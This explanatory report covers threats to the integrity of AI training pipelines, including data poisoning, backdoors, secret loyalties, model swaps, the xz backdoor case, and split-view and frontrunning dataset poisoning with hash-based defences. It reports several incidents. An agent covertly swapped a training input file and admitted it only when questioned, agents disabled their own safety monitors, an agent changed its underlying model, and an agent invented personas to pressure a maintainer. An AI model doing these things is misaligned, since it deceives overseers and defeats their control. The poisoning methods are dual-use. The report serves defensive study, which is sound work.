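# Protecting AI training pipelines against tampering with data and weights

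## Where can a training pipeline be tampered with, and by whom?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of billions of numbers called weights, which determine what it writes in reply to any text. Software sets the weights during training by adjusting them over and over until the model predicts a huge collection of example text well. The training pipeline is everything that turns raw data into released weights: data collection and filtering, the training code, the machines, the saved intermediate copies of the weights, later fine-tuning, and release.

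Someone who secretly changes any part of the pipeline can change the model it produces. They might make the model worse at its job, or make it serve them without its owner or users noticing. Data, code and weights have integrity as long as nobody has changed them secretly or without authorization.

Integrity differs from confidentiality, which is the secrecy of information. A thief who copies a company's weights breaches confidentiality, but the company's own model works as before. If an intruder alters the weights without copying them, that breaches integrity, and the company may go on serving the altered model for months. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argue that companies and governments have given integrity too little attention. Companies guard against outages because outages cost them money, and the research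 institute RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft, but Banerjee and Aarne found nothing comparable for tampering.

### From web crawl to release

A new model usually starts with a web crawl, in which a program visits billions of pages and saves their text. Each saved page or code file becomes a training sample. An attacker at this stage needs no access to the company, because they can put up a web page or a public code repository and wait for the crawler to save it. Placing or altering training samples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants is called data poisoning. If someone posts hundreds of answers on a programming forum that all recommend the same unsafe way to store passwords, a coding model trained on the forum may recommend it too.

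The developer then filters the crawl to remove spam, duplicates and harmful material. Some filters are small trained models, which attackers can also tamper with. Banerjee and Aarne describe attackers who replace a good filter with a less accurate one, and attackers who poison the examples from which the filter learns. Both attacks let bad samples through without the attacker having to alter the main dataset. An attacker who can only read the filter's code can still learn what it catches and write poison that it misses, so a breach of confidentiality can lead to a breach of integrity.

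Next comes pre-training, the long and expensive phase in which the model learns to predict text. In its simplest form, each training step follows this rule:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient(old weights, batch)

The batch is the group of samples used in the step. The gradient has one entry per weight, which measures how much the model's error on the batch would rise if that weight increased slightly, so subtracting the gradient reduces the error. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the change. Real runs use more elaborate versions of this rule, but it still shows fairly well where an attacker could tamper with training. An attacker can change the samples in a batch or their order, change the code that computes the gradient, change the learning rate or another hyperparameter (a setting that people choose for the run), or edit the old weights directly. A taxonomy of attacks on machine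 learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) also identifies the random number generator and third-party libraries, which are often open source, as code that an attacker might modify.

Large training runs last for weeks or months, and machines fail during them, so the training code regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state at a given step. If a run saves one every 1,000 steps and crashes at step 40,600, it can restart from step 40,000. Anyone who edits the saved file before the restart alters the rest of the run. Checkpoints also pass between organisations, since many developers build on models that others trained. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned checkpoints, like poisoned datasets, can let an attacker run code on a victim's computer.

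After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, also known as post-training, on smaller sets of example conversations and human ratings. The ratings are a kind of label, the answer or score that goes with a sample, and an attacker who flips enough of them can teach the model to prefer bad answers without having to write any text. Most of this data is private, so Banerjee and Aarne think that an attacker usually needs inside access to poison it. They also think such an attack is more likely to succeed, because an insider can study the filters and because companies probably vet this data less strictly than text from the open web. However, some companies also train on feedback from users, so a group of outsiders could coax bad answers out of the model and then give those answers a "thumbs up".

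Finally, the company copies the finished weights to its servers or publishes them for download. An attacker at this stage does not need to poison any training data. In a model swap, they train a compromised model elsewhere and replace the legitimate weights with its weights. An easier variant is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. Banerjee and Aarne treat poisoned training data as the main route of attack and swaps as a further concern. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its publisher labels as rough, gives swaps more emphasis. Its author suspects that leading AI companies do not yet reliably prevent swaps, and that where they don't, a swap is probably the easiest path to a compromised model. The two views are compatible because an attacker's options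 depend on their access. An outsider has little choice except to poison public data, while someone who can already write to the production servers has no reason to try to get poisoned data past filters.

Two standard computer security tools, cryptographic hashes and digital signatures, can reveal that a file has been swapped. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing one comma in a terabyte of text produces a completely different hash. A digital signature ties a hash to a person or organisation. The signer computes the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a laboratory signs its weights and a download site offers an altered copy under the old signature, the check fails. The check does not detect alterations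 made before the laboratory signed.

### Why a changed model is hard to spot

Programmers who suspect tampering in ordinary software can use a standard tool to find the lines that differ between two versions, then read those lines to work out what they do. The same comparison between two sets of weights is close to useless, because a single legitimate training step slightly changes nearly every number, and a reader can't interpret any individual number.

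A poisoned sample changes the weights in the same way as any other sample. Under the rule above, it contributes to the gradient of its batch, the step adds the result to the weights, and thousands of later steps add their own changes on top. Nothing in the final file distinguishes the attacker's contribution from the rest. Banerjee and Aarne see this as the central difference from software security, since a security tool can flag altered code but poisoned data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model. Searching the dataset for the poison is not much easier, because a few hundred documents among billions can be enough to compromise a model.

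Crude changes to the weights are detectable. If an attacker sets many weights to zero, an inspector can count the zeros. If the attacker adds random noise, the model's error jumps, and engineers who have logged the error at each checkpoint will notice. An attacker who wants to stay hidden will therefore prefer to change the weights through training, or to swap in a model that performs as well as the original.

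A backdoor defeats simple behavioural testing, the obvious alternative to reading a model's weights. It is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. For example, a coding model might write sound code until it meets a file that contains a particular variable name, and then leave out the password check. Testers who never type that name see a normal model. NIST points out that a backdoor attack requires influence over the model's input as well as its training, because somebody has to get the trigger in front of the finished model. An intelligence service with people inside the target organisation may only need to add a line to a shared file.

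### Sabotage and subversion

Attackers also differ in what they want from the model. Banerjee and Aarne separate sabotage, which degrades a model, from subversion, which makes it advance the attacker's interests. A saboteur might leave a rival's model less capable or more expensive to run. Developers can usually detect this because they measure performance all the time. Banerjee and Aarne concede that sabotage is unlikely while AI matters little to weapons development, but expect the incentive to grow as AI becomes more important to it.

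The mildest form of subversion is a broad bias, such as a consistent slant towards one government. Because the slant appears in ordinary use, evaluators can find it by asking many political questions, though they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Triggered backdoors are harder to find, for the reasons above, and are already feasible. The most serious form is what Banerjee and Aarne call a sophisticated secret loyalty. A model with such a loyalty would work for the attacker in many kinds of situations without a trigger, choosing for itself when to act and when to behave normally. Forethought expects attacks of this kind to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because such a model could then pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build.

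Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this, but may acquire them in the near future. Their reasoning implies that the same poisoned data that produces a simple backdoor in a weak model could produce something much more flexible in a strong one. However, they doubt that poisoned data scattered across the web could ever be precise enough to install a full loyalty.

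Experiments from 2026 have narrowed the gap by producing models with narrow loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to favour a particular politician. When a user shows signs of extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model encourages the user to act on them, even through violence. With everyone else it behaves as a standard assistant. The trigger is a kind of person, which a tester is less likely to find than a code word. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, loyalties that evade black-box audits, in which testers question a model without seeing its weights, are already possible in models whose weights are public. Forethought had guessed in January 2026 that such audits could probably catch a secret loyalty, which now looks too optimistic for narrow loyalties. The experiments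 don't overturn Banerjee and Aarne's judgement about broad, self-directed loyalties, because the model has one fixed behaviour and does no planning on the politician's behalf.

### The attackers

An outsider who can only publish text has the weakest position but the cheapest attack, and a poisoned page can sit on the web for years until a crawler collects it. The outsider cannot know whether the poison will survive filtering or have the intended effect, which is why Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray". It can still work. They cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on, which gave users a way around the model's safety rules in 2025. Banerjee and Aarne expect terrorist groups, with small budgets and modest skills, to attempt attacks at about this level.

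A patient insider has legitimate access, knows which logs nobody reads, and may spend years earning trust before tampering, as the contributor behind the 2024 backdoor in the xz compression tool did. Their motive may be ideology, a grievance or recruitment by a foreign service, and they have only their own access and skill to work with. Junior engineers deserve as much attention as senior ones, because they handle the data and weights directly and attract less notice. The threat of prosecution deters some insiders, although Banerjee and Aarne believe no court has yet tested whether the main American computer-crime law applies to an employee who subverts a model using authorized access.

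Executives have an advantage over other insiders. A chief executive can often override a security control, explain away unusual access as a business need and influence the review that follows. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a leader whose company pulled far ahead in AI might be tempted to make its models loyal to them personally. A rule that the chief executive can waive cannot protect against this.

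A state-level attacker is an intelligence service that can combine hacking, recruited staff and access to suppliers over years. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to attack. States have the money and experience, and are restrained mostly by the diplomatic consequences of getting caught and a limited stock of unknown software flaws to exploit. In the fictional 2028 scenario that opens *AI Integrity*, Chinese operatives steal the passwords of several engineers at an AI company and use them to work out how its data filters operate. They then flood public code repositories with samples that will pass the filters. The resulting coding model inserts subtle flaws only when it detects signs of American software, and rarely enough that they look like ordinary mistakes. The company takes nine months to find out. The scenario shows how a state can use inside knowledge to poison training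 data from outside, without editing the company's own dataset.

The last attacker is an AI agent, a model that a company lets work on its own with software tools. Many laboratories now use agents to write code and run experiments, so a misaligned agent, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could reach the training of its successors. Staff decide how much access it has. Banerjee and Aarne thought current models were probably not capable enough for such an attack. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that. The researchers placed twelve models in a simulated AI company, where each found a record of its own objections to a planned training run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 trials. In the trial described most fully, it replaced an input file with one that had no effect. The training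 job loaded the file without comparing it with the approved version, and the logs showed success. The model admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions.

Of the other eleven models, ten never interfered covertly in 200 trials and one did so once. Most of the ten sometimes intervened openly. Lynch and colleagues had searched for a scenario that would provoke covert interference, and in 12 of Gemini's 20 trials its output included a remark that it might be facing a test. The rates therefore don't show how often models would interfere in ordinary use. But the trials clearly show that a model can alter a run and hide the change, at least where nobody checks the inputs.

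Real incidents have been less elaborate. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents on two internal coding jobs had switched off or weakened tools meant to catch misbehaviour (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*). Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that a testing laboratory saw an agent change its own underlying model without human instruction. Unauthorised changes to weights can happen without a spy or any intent to do harm.

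### Two questions for any defence

These attackers can also work together, and a defence that stops one may do nothing against another. When assessing a defence, it helps to ask what tampering would get past it unnoticed and which people or machines must be trustworthy for it to work.

A developer who records a dataset's hash when collection is complete can detect later edits to the stored copy, because its hash will no longer match the record. The check will not reveal poison that an outsider published before then, because the poison was already in the dataset when the hash was recorded. An insider who can edit both the dataset and the recorded hash can also defeat the check by making the two match again.

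## What did the xz utils backdoor show about a patient insider?

The contributor behind the xz backdoor of 2024 prepared the tampered releases and signed them as genuine. XZ Utils is free software for compressing files, made up of programs and libraries, and many basic parts of Linux depend on it. The case involved no AI, but nearly all of it took place on public mailing lists and in a public code history. Outsiders could therefore reconstruct it day by day, which would be much harder after a similar attack inside a private company.

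### Two years of useful work

XZ Utils depended for years on one volunteer, Lasse Collin, who designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a patch (a proposed code change) that added a harmless settings file. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) records that Tan then sent more harmless patches, and that on 7 February 2022 Collin merged the first change that listed Tan's email address as the author's.

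The pressure on Collin began on 22 April, when an account named Jigar Kumar complained that one of Tan's patches was still waiting, although Collin had already accepted four others. On 19 May, a second account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still looked after the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar wrote on 7 June that "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer", meaning someone who can accept changes and publish releases. Collin replied the next day that he had long-term mental health issues and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Ens expressed sympathy on 21 June and suggested that he hand over part of the project. By 29 June, Collin was describing Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

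The journalist Brian Krebs later observed that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox thinks someone probably invented the accounts to push Collin into giving Tan more control.

By 30 December 2022, Tan could change the code directly and, as The Intercept (2024) reported, without anyone's approval. Tan gained the power to publish releases in 2023, though the sources differ slightly on when. According to Cox, Tan built a first release, version 5.4.2, on 18 March. Collin later wrote, in review notes on the website of Tukaani, the project's home, that Tan only marked that version in the code history, while Collin built and signed the archive that people downloaded. Tan made and signed the archives from version 5.4.3 onwards.

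In those notes Collin went through Tan's changes month by month and found nearly all of them sound, sometimes after corrections. He dates the first change that prepared for the backdoor to January 2024. Others suspect earlier changes. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, point to November 2021, when Tan replaced a function in a different project with a less secure version, but they can't say whether this was part of the plot. In June 2023, an account named Hans Jansen contributed code that the backdoor later relied on, though Cox concedes it could have been an innocent speed improvement. Whichever date is right, Tan did well over a year of real work on xz before the attack took shape.

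### The tampered releases

On 23 February 2024, Tan added files to the test data folder. Two of them contained the backdoor in scrambled form. Developers of a compression program need test files, including deliberately damaged ones, to check how the program handles them. According to the folder's README, which predates Tan, many of the files were handmade and had no source that was easier to read.

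Tan published version 5.6.0 the next day. Programmers could get its source code from the public repository, which records every change, or from a release archive, a single file that a maintainer prepares for each version. Tan altered a build script, part of the instructions for turning source code into a working program, and put the altered version only in the archive. When someone used the archive to build a package for Debian, Fedora or a similar version of Linux, the script extracted the hidden code from the test files and added it to the compression library. Anyone reading the repository would have found two more unreadable test files but no code that used them maliciously.

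The backdoor targeted SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. The standard SSH server does not use xz, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributors had added a feature that indirectly loaded xz's compression library. On those systems, the backdoor let anyone with the attacker's secret key run commands on a server without logging in.

Tan then had to get the new version adopted. Debian added it to its "unstable" development edition on 26 February, and Tan began emailing a Fedora developer the next day. On 29 February, a developer of the software that linked SSH to xz proposed an unrelated clean-up, which would apparently have removed the attacker's route into SSH. Cox mentions speculation that the attacker hurried after learning of this in advance. From 4 March, Red Hat's systems began to report memory errors in the library. Tan published a supposed fix on 8 March, quietly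 replaced the hidden files on 9 March and released version 5.6.1 the same day. Hans Jansen reappeared on 25 March and asked Debian to adopt the update. Other unknown accounts supported the request, and Debian adopted the update on 27 March.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, had meanwhile noticed that SSH logins on his Debian test systems were using a lot of processor time. A failed login that used to take 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He traced the delay to the compression library and privately alerted Debian and other distributors on 28 March, the same day Tan asked Ubuntu to take version 5.6.1. He published his warning, Freund (2024), *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, on 29 March, two years and five months after Tan's first patch, and said in it that he was not a security researcher. Few stable systems had installed the tampered versions by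 then.

### How the controls performed

XZ Utils had code review, but nothing enforced it. Collin read much of Tan's work, repaired a memory leak and reversed changes he disliked. Lins and colleagues recommend a setting that blocks any change until a second person approves it, but that alone would probably not have stopped this attack. A second reviewer would have seen test files with a plausible purpose and unreadable contents, but not the altered script, because it wasn't in the repository. Reviewers also miss things they can see. On 28 February, a stray full stop in the code disabled a check for Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can do. Collin is recorded as having committed the change. Cox thinks he probably overlooked the full stop, and Collin's notes support that reading, since they report no sign of forged names.

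The releases carried valid signatures made with Tan's own key. The Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen (2025) explains in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* that a valid signature proves only that the holder of some key signed the content. XZ's signatures worked as designed, but the project had given the attacker the authority to sign. The signatures did help with the clean-up, because Collin (2024), who posts as Larhzu, could tell users that whoever had signed an archive, Tan or himself, had also made it. Collin then checked Tan's earlier archives and found nothing malicious in them.

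Automated testing came closer to detecting the tampering. Google runs a free service, OSS-Fuzz, that feeds malformed input to open-source programs to find faults. Tan became the contact for its xz reports in March 2023, and in July asked Google to leave the feature that Hans Jansen's code had introduced out of the tests. A program labelled the request as ready to merge because Tan was a listed contact with a record of contributions, and OSS-Fuzz accepted it soon afterwards. Lins and colleagues see the request as preparation to avoid detection. The exclusion may have made little difference, since Freund found that the backdoor installed itself only during Debian-style or Red Hat-style package builds, which this kind of testing would not normally involve.

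The project's own tests also didn't stop the attack. According to Collin, the test script tries to decompress every file in the folder, including the two malicious ones, which Freund had thought the tests ignored. But checking whether a file decompresses properly doesn't show what the file is for.

The memory errors in March, which appeared nine days after the release, were a real warning sign, and Freund lists them among the symptoms that made him suspicious. But Tan, the maintainer who had caused the errors, was left to explain them, and supplied a false explanation along with a better-hidden backdoor. A laboratory could avoid this weakness with fairly little effort. When a change produces a warning sign, someone other than the person who made it should investigate.

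Comparing the 5.6.0 archive with the repository, or with an archive Collin had built himself, would have exposed the altered script before anyone ran it. Collin had made the second kind of comparison for version 5.4.5, after noticing odd file permissions in Tan's archive. He found no other problem and let that release go ahead.

Few distributors routinely compared release archives with their repositories, because legitimate archives also differ from the repository. Maintainers add manuals and ready-made configuration files, and *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, a post on the Josefsson blog, describes checking all these differences by hand as hard and boring. Lins and colleagues looked at roughly 61 Debian packages that popular server software relies on. Only 10 used an archive generated automatically from the repository, and for 9 the researchers could not establish where the code had come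 from. The podcast Open Source Security (2025) calls the xz backdoor nearly impossible to detect. That seems right for someone who read only the repository, but too pessimistic for a distributor willing to compare the repository with the archive.

In *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), a discussion among Debian developers, Vincent Bernat raised a good objection to relying on this check. He argued that if Debian had built from the repository, the attacker would have put the script there. Another participant reasonably replied that more developers build and test from the repository, so someone might have noticed sooner. The check would have caught the attack that Tan carried out, and an attacker who expected the check would have had to hide the script in the repository, where more people might read it.

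Reproducible builds give identical output whenever anyone repeats them from the same source. If every packager had started from the tampered archive, they would all have produced the same backdoor, and comparing their builds would not have revealed it. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, instead built the library once from the archive and once from the repository and compared the results. On NixOS, the version of Linux that he helps to develop, the two libraries were identical because the backdoor did not install itself there. When he imitated the conditions it checked for, the library from the archive was about 258 kilobytes and the one from the repository about 210. The method therefore works only in a build environment that the attacker has targeted.

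Other developers removed the route that the attack had used. By mid-April 2024, the OpenSSH team had written its own version of the feature that distributors had been adding, so the SSH server no longer needed to load the xz compression library (Solar Designer, 2024). This also protects SSH from a future malicious xz maintainer, even if nobody detects them.

### Who was Jia Tan?

Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind the name. Freund considered whether someone had broken into an honest developer's computer, but thought this less likely because Tan had spent weeks discussing the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. The project's own list of authors, in a copy on the FreeBSD code review site, names Tan "and the team behind him" as responsible. The supporting accounts make a team plausible, although one person can run several accounts.

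State sponsorship is an inference from the patience and skill of the operation. Lins and colleagues suggest that a sophisticated organisation with stable funding was behind it, but present this as speculation. Attempts to find harder evidence have gone badly. In the thread *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Colomar (2024) suggested that changes stamped with unusual time zones marked Tan's visits to an intelligence agency, but Hess (2024) disputed this. Two days later, Colomar reported a mistake in his analysis, saying that the recent stamps seemed to come from Tan reworking some of Collin's changes. Collin's notes give similarly ordinary explanations, such as one developer committing work in the other's name by agreement.

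### How far the comparison with AI training goes

The test files are the closest parallel to AI training, because nobody expects to be able to read a compressed test file, just as nobody reads the billions of documents in a training set. Collin points out that the malicious files are harmless without the script, so Tan had to smuggle that in too, and a comparison could expose it. A laboratory is worse off in this respect, because poisoned training samples don't need a second component. The developer's own unaltered training code is enough to turn them into model behaviour.

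A laboratory also has no easy way to make the comparison that would have caught Tan. A packager can rebuild a small library from its public source and check the result against the official one. To check in the same way that weights came from the approved data and code, a laboratory would have to repeat at least part of the training.

Laboratories have a large advantage in knowing who works for them. Tan operated for years under what was presumably a false name, but an employer can check identity documents, record what each engineer does on its machines, and require every release to come from a central system rather than somebody's own computer. However, Lins and colleagues note that an attacker can bribe or extort a person with a genuine identity, and that employment contracts are a weak deterrent because a careful attacker always keeps an innocent explanation ready. Tan had one for the test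 files, the fuzzing request and the memory errors. If Collin's dating is right, even a thorough review of Tan's work on xz at the end of 2023 would have concluded that Tan was a productive colleague.

Vetting employees also does not screen the volunteers who maintain the open-source libraries that many training programs use. An attacker who could not get through a laboratory's hiring process might instead try to become the maintainer of one of those libraries, and may no longer need people to run the pressure campaign. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) disclosed that an AI agent under test had invented online identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve malicious code, which the maintainer refused to do.

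Secrecy also hurts laboratories by limiting who can discover tampering. Freund could trace a half-second delay into another project's code because that code was public, and specialists around the world joined the analysis within days. Lins and colleagues report that many experts on the case believe similar attacks are possible in closed company software, where only employees could discover them.

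An engineer as alert as Freund would probably have fewer clues to a poisoned model. The xz backdoor was slow because its hidden code searched through tables in the computer's memory whenever the SSH server started. A poisoned model has no extra code to run. In a standard design, the computer does the same multiplications and additions for each word whatever values the weights hold, so a backdoored copy answers about as fast as a clean one. It also produces no memory errors. The engineer would have only the model's answers to check, and those may look normal when the trigger is absent.

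Repairing the damage would also be harder for an AI laboratory than it was for xz. Collin had kept the main website and a separate copy of the code on servers that Tan could not reach. He could have purged the malicious files from the project's history by dropping eight changes, but he left the files in place because he considered them harmless. He published clean releases on 29 May 2024, two months after the discovery. A laboratory could delete poisoned samples from its dataset, but it could not simply subtract their effect from the weights. The surest remedy would be to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model saw the samples, provided that the insider had not been able to alter the checkpoint too.

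## Can hashing keep a web dataset the same as the one its curators saw?

The xz attacker exploited a gap between the code people could review and the archive they downloaded. Many web datasets have a similar gap because their curators publish a list of links instead of the data itself. A developer may download the data years after the curators looked at it, and by then some links lead to different content.

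### Lists of links

LAION, a non-profit organisation, publishes some of the largest open datasets for training image models. Its LAION-5B has more than five billion entries, each pairing the web address of an image with a caption. LAION (2023) explained that its datasets contain links to images, not the images themselves. Anyone who wants the images has to run a program that visits every address and saves what it finds there.

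Curators share lists of image addresses instead of the images themselves partly because the lists are much smaller. For the largest collection of DataComp, a research project on building better image datasets, the list takes up 3 terabytes and the images take up 450. Copyright and privacy are also reasons, since handing out copies of other people's photographs carries legal risks that sharing a list of addresses mostly avoids.

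In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes web content after a dataset's curator saw it and before the trainer downloads it. The easiest way is to buy an expired domain. When a website owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can register it and control what every dataset link to it returns. The attacker can then serve poisoned images for as long as they pay the domain fee, without having to break into a website or guess when a developer will download the dataset.

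In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) searched ten popular datasets for expired domains on sale and worked out what an attacker would have to pay for them. For 60 dollars a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, which has about 400 million entries, or in the similar COYO-700M. Older datasets were more exposed. Expired domains hosted about 6.5% of the images in PubFig, a collection of faces from 2010, but only 0.3% of those in the English part of LAION-5B. Even a new dataset could be exposed. On the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under 1,000 dollars, because domains had expired during the nearly one year its curators spent collecting them.

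To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so they poisoned nothing. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests. In six months, they counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

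The researchers tested the poison on a private copy of LAION-400M. An attacker who buys a domain can change the image but not the caption, which is fixed in the published list. So they chose 1,000 captions that mentioned, say, an apple, and replaced all their images with the same unrelated picture, so that a model trained on the data would learn to call that picture an apple. This worked for 60% of the ten pictures and labels they tried. In a second experiment, they put harmless pictures under captions that the dataset marked as unsafe. About 90% of those pictures then triggered the filter that the image generator Stable Diffusion uses to block sexual and other unsuitable content. Both experiments involved replacing 1,000 images per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset.

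Both success rates are rough because retraining was expensive, so they come from ten targets in a single trained model. The attack also changes only how a model responds to one chosen picture, which is much less than giving it a hidden loyalty. The experiment does establish that an attacker with a budget of 1,000 dollars for domains and no control over the captions can reliably get some effect.

Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used the method. They searched for domains that had both changed hands and changed their images. In Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a dataset of 3.3 million images for which they had the original files, the only confirmed match was a domain squatter who returned an advertisement for every image. Their search of LAION-400M was weaker and could have missed a small attack. Nobody had kept the original files, so they compared numerical summaries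 of the images, and they inspected only a few thousand of the dataset's 5.6 million domains.

The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference complained that the attack exposes no new flaw, since it works only where standard integrity protection is missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked that protection. The reviewers have a point about novelty, and it is reassuring because defenders already have the remedy and only need to use it.

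### Poison that arrives just before the snapshot

Curators who publish the data itself close the split-view gap, but an attacker can still time an edit to get it into the published copy. Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to scrape its live site and instead publishes snapshots of all its articles. It starts a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if a malicious edit is still live when its article is copied, it stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning poisoning.

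The attacker needs to know when the snapshot program will reach a given article. The program works through articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so the last snapshot gives a good estimate:

expected time = start of this snapshot + (time the article was reached last time − start of last snapshot)

If the program reached an article nine hours into the previous snapshot, it will reach it about nine hours into the next one. Most of these predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes. Allowing also for uncertainty about the previous snapshot, the researchers assumed that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the right moment. In the edit records, about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia, with a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied and a maximum of about 25%. They acknowledge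 that Wikipedia would presumably block anyone who edited on that scale, but an attacker who wants a few hundred poisoned pages would need far fewer edits.

They proposed two remedies. Wikipedia could visit its articles in random order when taking a snapshot, so an attacker would have to keep an edit in place for the whole snapshot. If moderators take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism and the snapshot lasts 24 hours, this protects about 1 − 2.5/24, or roughly 90%, of articles. This assumes that the attacker does not restore the edit from another account. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Extending the review window from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits that moderators reverse from 50% to 90%, leaving a fifth as many in the snapshot.

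Delay looks like the better remedy, because it leaves an attacker little to gain from knowing the snapshot schedule. However, both remedies depend on a person noticing that an edit is malicious. An attacker can choose neglected articles, or make changes that look reasonable to a human reader and affect only a model. Hashing would not help, because the snapshot already contains the poison when Wikipedia publishes it.

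### From a single hash to a Merkle tree

Hashing stops split-view poisoning. The curator computes a hash of each image when collecting it and publishes the hash beside the link. The downloader hashes the image it receives and discards it if the two hashes differ. The hash has to cover the image itself. LAION-5B originally came with hashes of each address and caption, which stay the same when someone replaces the image.

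The list of hashes then needs protection too, because anyone who can edit it can make an altered image pass. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes for five billion records fill 160 gigabytes, which is too much to print in a newspaper or read out over the phone. A Merkle tree reduces them to one hash, the root, that fixes every record. For four records, A to D, the curator first hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs:

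hA = H(A), hB = H(B), hC = H(C), hD = H(D)

hAB = H(hA ‖ hB)

hCD = H(hC ‖ hD)

root = H(hAB ‖ hCD)

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two hashes end to end. If someone changes one pixel in C, hC changes, which changes hCD, which changes the root.

The tree also lets a person check one record without having the rest. Suppose an auditor has only the root and wants to know whether C is in the dataset. The developer sends C, hD and hAB. The auditor hashes C, joins the result to hD and hashes again to get hCD. The auditor then joins hAB to hCD, hashes once more and compares the result with the root. To pass off a different record as C, an attacker would have to find other inputs that produce the same root, which nobody knows how to do with SHA-256.

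That proof needed two hashes for four records, and each doubling of the dataset adds one more. Five billion is between 2³² (about 4.3 billion) and 2³³ (about 8.6 billion), so a proof for LAION-5B needs at most 33 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up about a kilobyte. With a single hash of the whole dataset, the auditor would have to read hundreds of terabytes to check one picture.

The curator has to decide what each hashed record includes. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, a small study of a model that recognises vehicles by sound, Dahme (2025) hashes each sample's identifier and label together with its files, so relabelling a single truck as a car changes the root. The training program computes the root before loading any data and stops if the result doesn't match the signed root.

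### Keeping the copy that matches

A developer who finds a mismatch needs an unaltered copy to go back to. Snapshot pinning means training only on a stored copy of a dataset whose hash was recorded earlier. Later changes on the web don't affect the stored copy, but the first download is still exposed to split-view poisoning unless the curator published hashes. A company that crawls the web itself and trains on the pages it saved isn't exposed in this way, because it is both curator and trainer. In that case, pinning mainly protects against tampering by people with access to the company's storage.

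Write-once storage accepts new files but blocks changes to existing ones, including deletion, until a preset date, so an engineer with ordinary access cannot quietly edit a sample. Someone who can administer the storage, or replace it with another system, may still be able to.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to delete data, however. After researchers at Stanford reported in December 2023 that LAION-5B included links to images of child sexual abuse, LAION withdrew the dataset and later removed 2,236 suspect links, according to LAION (2024). A developer who had locked the images in write-once storage would have needed a way to override the lock. Whoever controls the override can tamper with the data, so the override needs at least as much protection as the files.

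The developer can catch both tampering and failing disks by periodically re-hashing the stored data and comparing the result with the recorded root. At 10 gigabytes a second, reading DataComp's 450 terabytes would take about twelve and a half hours. An insider who knows the schedule could alter a file after one check, wait for a training run to use it, and restore it before the next check. The developer can prevent this by having the training program check each sample when loading it.

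Models seldom train on the raw files. img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests that Carlini and colleagues logged, shrinks images to 256 pixels by default but records the hash of the original file, so someone could alter the smaller copy without affecting that hash. Developers also filter text and convert it into numbers before training. They therefore have to hash the output of each stage as well, and keep a signed record of how each output was produced from the previous one.

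### The cost of exact matching

Websites often recompress images, crop them or upload sharper versions for harmless reasons, and any of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues compared a copy of the CC3M dataset downloaded in 2018 with what the same links returned in 2023. Of the original 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their old hashes. A developer who enforced the hashes would have lost two-thirds of the original dataset, nearly all of it presumably for no security benefit.

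In LAION-400M, the researchers counted 175 million changed images five months after release and 183 million after nine months, or about 45% of the dataset. Their similarity measure ignores very small differences, so an exact hash would probably have rejected even more. The count hardly rose between the two downloads, which suggests to me that some of the difference came from how people processed the images and that websites weren't changing that quickly throughout, though the study doesn't settle this.

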